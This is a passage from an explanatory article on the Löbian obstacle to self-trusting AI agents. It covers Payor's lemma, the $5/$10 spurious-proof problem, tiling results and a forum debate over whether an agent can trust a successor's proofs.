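*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the assumption in line 3 with one that allows an error. If the agent's estimate of how well it will choose is wrong by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. Under further assumptions, the average error approaches zero for an agent that learns from repeated decisions. But an average can approach zero even if large errors still happen occasionally, and one bad modification might be impossible to undo.

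Demski returned to logical induction in 2026 in a project with Anson Berns. *What comes with cheap math?* describes their attempt to work out when one logical inductor should defer to another, as a model of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They used Claude to develop the results and check proofs in Lean. Demski found several large gaps between the written arguments and what Lean had verified, and was still working through the results. The model leaves out updateless decisions and self-fulfilling predictions.

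Any agent that compares expected utilities must evaluate actions it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that if the agent already knows it won't take an action, the usual formula divides zero by zero. Löb's theorem causes a similar problem for agents that rely on proofs. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and looks for a proof that one choice is better. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes $5. S is then true, because the agent doesn't take $10 and a conditional with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. This problem doesn't involve a successor, and an agent that fully trusted itself would still make the same mistake.

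### Doing without self-trust

The remaining proposals try to get useful results from proofs without the reflection principle. James Payor found a short relative of Löb's theorem:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof needs only D1 and D2:

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
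5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's lemma uses no self-referring sentence. Suppose each program in a group searches for a proof in PA of "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one. PA can prove from the programs' code that if such a proof exists, they all cooperate. This is the lemma's hypothesis with "we all cooperate" as x, so by the lemma they all cooperate.

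In PA, □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't. But the lemma also applies to notions of provability that fail D3, such as Feferman's. It works when finding a proof makes the sentence true, as with DUPOC's cooperation, so it doesn't help A with the red button.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to the successor problem, using Slepnev's chocolate setting. The program that accepts only provable winners rejects itself in this setting, but a change to the rule restores its trust in itself. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

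His idea is to prove that safety proofs will be found, instead of proving safety directly. In the robot arm example, A can prove that whenever B does b, B has found a T-proof of safe(b). This is line 2 of the earlier four-line argument, and it doesn't need reflection. If A's rule requires only this, A never has to step from "there is a proof that b is safe" to "b is safe". The designers take that step when they choose the rule. As with the contract between A and B, the agents remain tied to a theory they can't evaluate, and the designers have to be right about it.

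A 2021 LessWrong post went further and argued that the Löbian obstacle isn't a real obstacle. According to the post, any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that what it proves is true of the world. This assumption isn't part of the agent's logic, the post argued, because it concerns how the symbols relate to the things they describe. It applies equally to another agent's proofs, so A should trust B's proofs for the same reason it trusts its own.

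A commenter asked what the agent would do differently if it assumed that its logic is sound. If the assumption affects its decisions, we can describe the agent as using a stronger logic, made up of the original logic and the assumption. The agent can then trust others that use the original logic but not those that make the same assumption as itself, as in the chain of theories. If the assumption doesn't affect its decisions, the agent is the same as the one in the original paper, and it still can't approve B.

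The author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs about agents, but replied that B doesn't need to share the assumption. B only has to produce correct proofs in the original logic, whatever else it believes. This is right for an assistant that hands over its proofs. The commenter answered that an agent can accept a proof it has been shown, and that the obstacle concerns proofs nobody has seen yet. An agent that gives up control has to rely on those. If B must in turn decide whether to hand over control, B needs the assumption too, and A cannot endorse that assumption.

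The commenter distinguished between the rules an agent follows and the rules it would explicitly endorse. A chess program follows the rules of chess without believing that they are the right rules. An agent that reasons in a logic follows that logic but can endorse only weaker ones. The commenter thought a legitimate response was to base the agent's decisions on some other kind of system, which would decide when to use logic. That system would have to solve the problem of trust in its own way.
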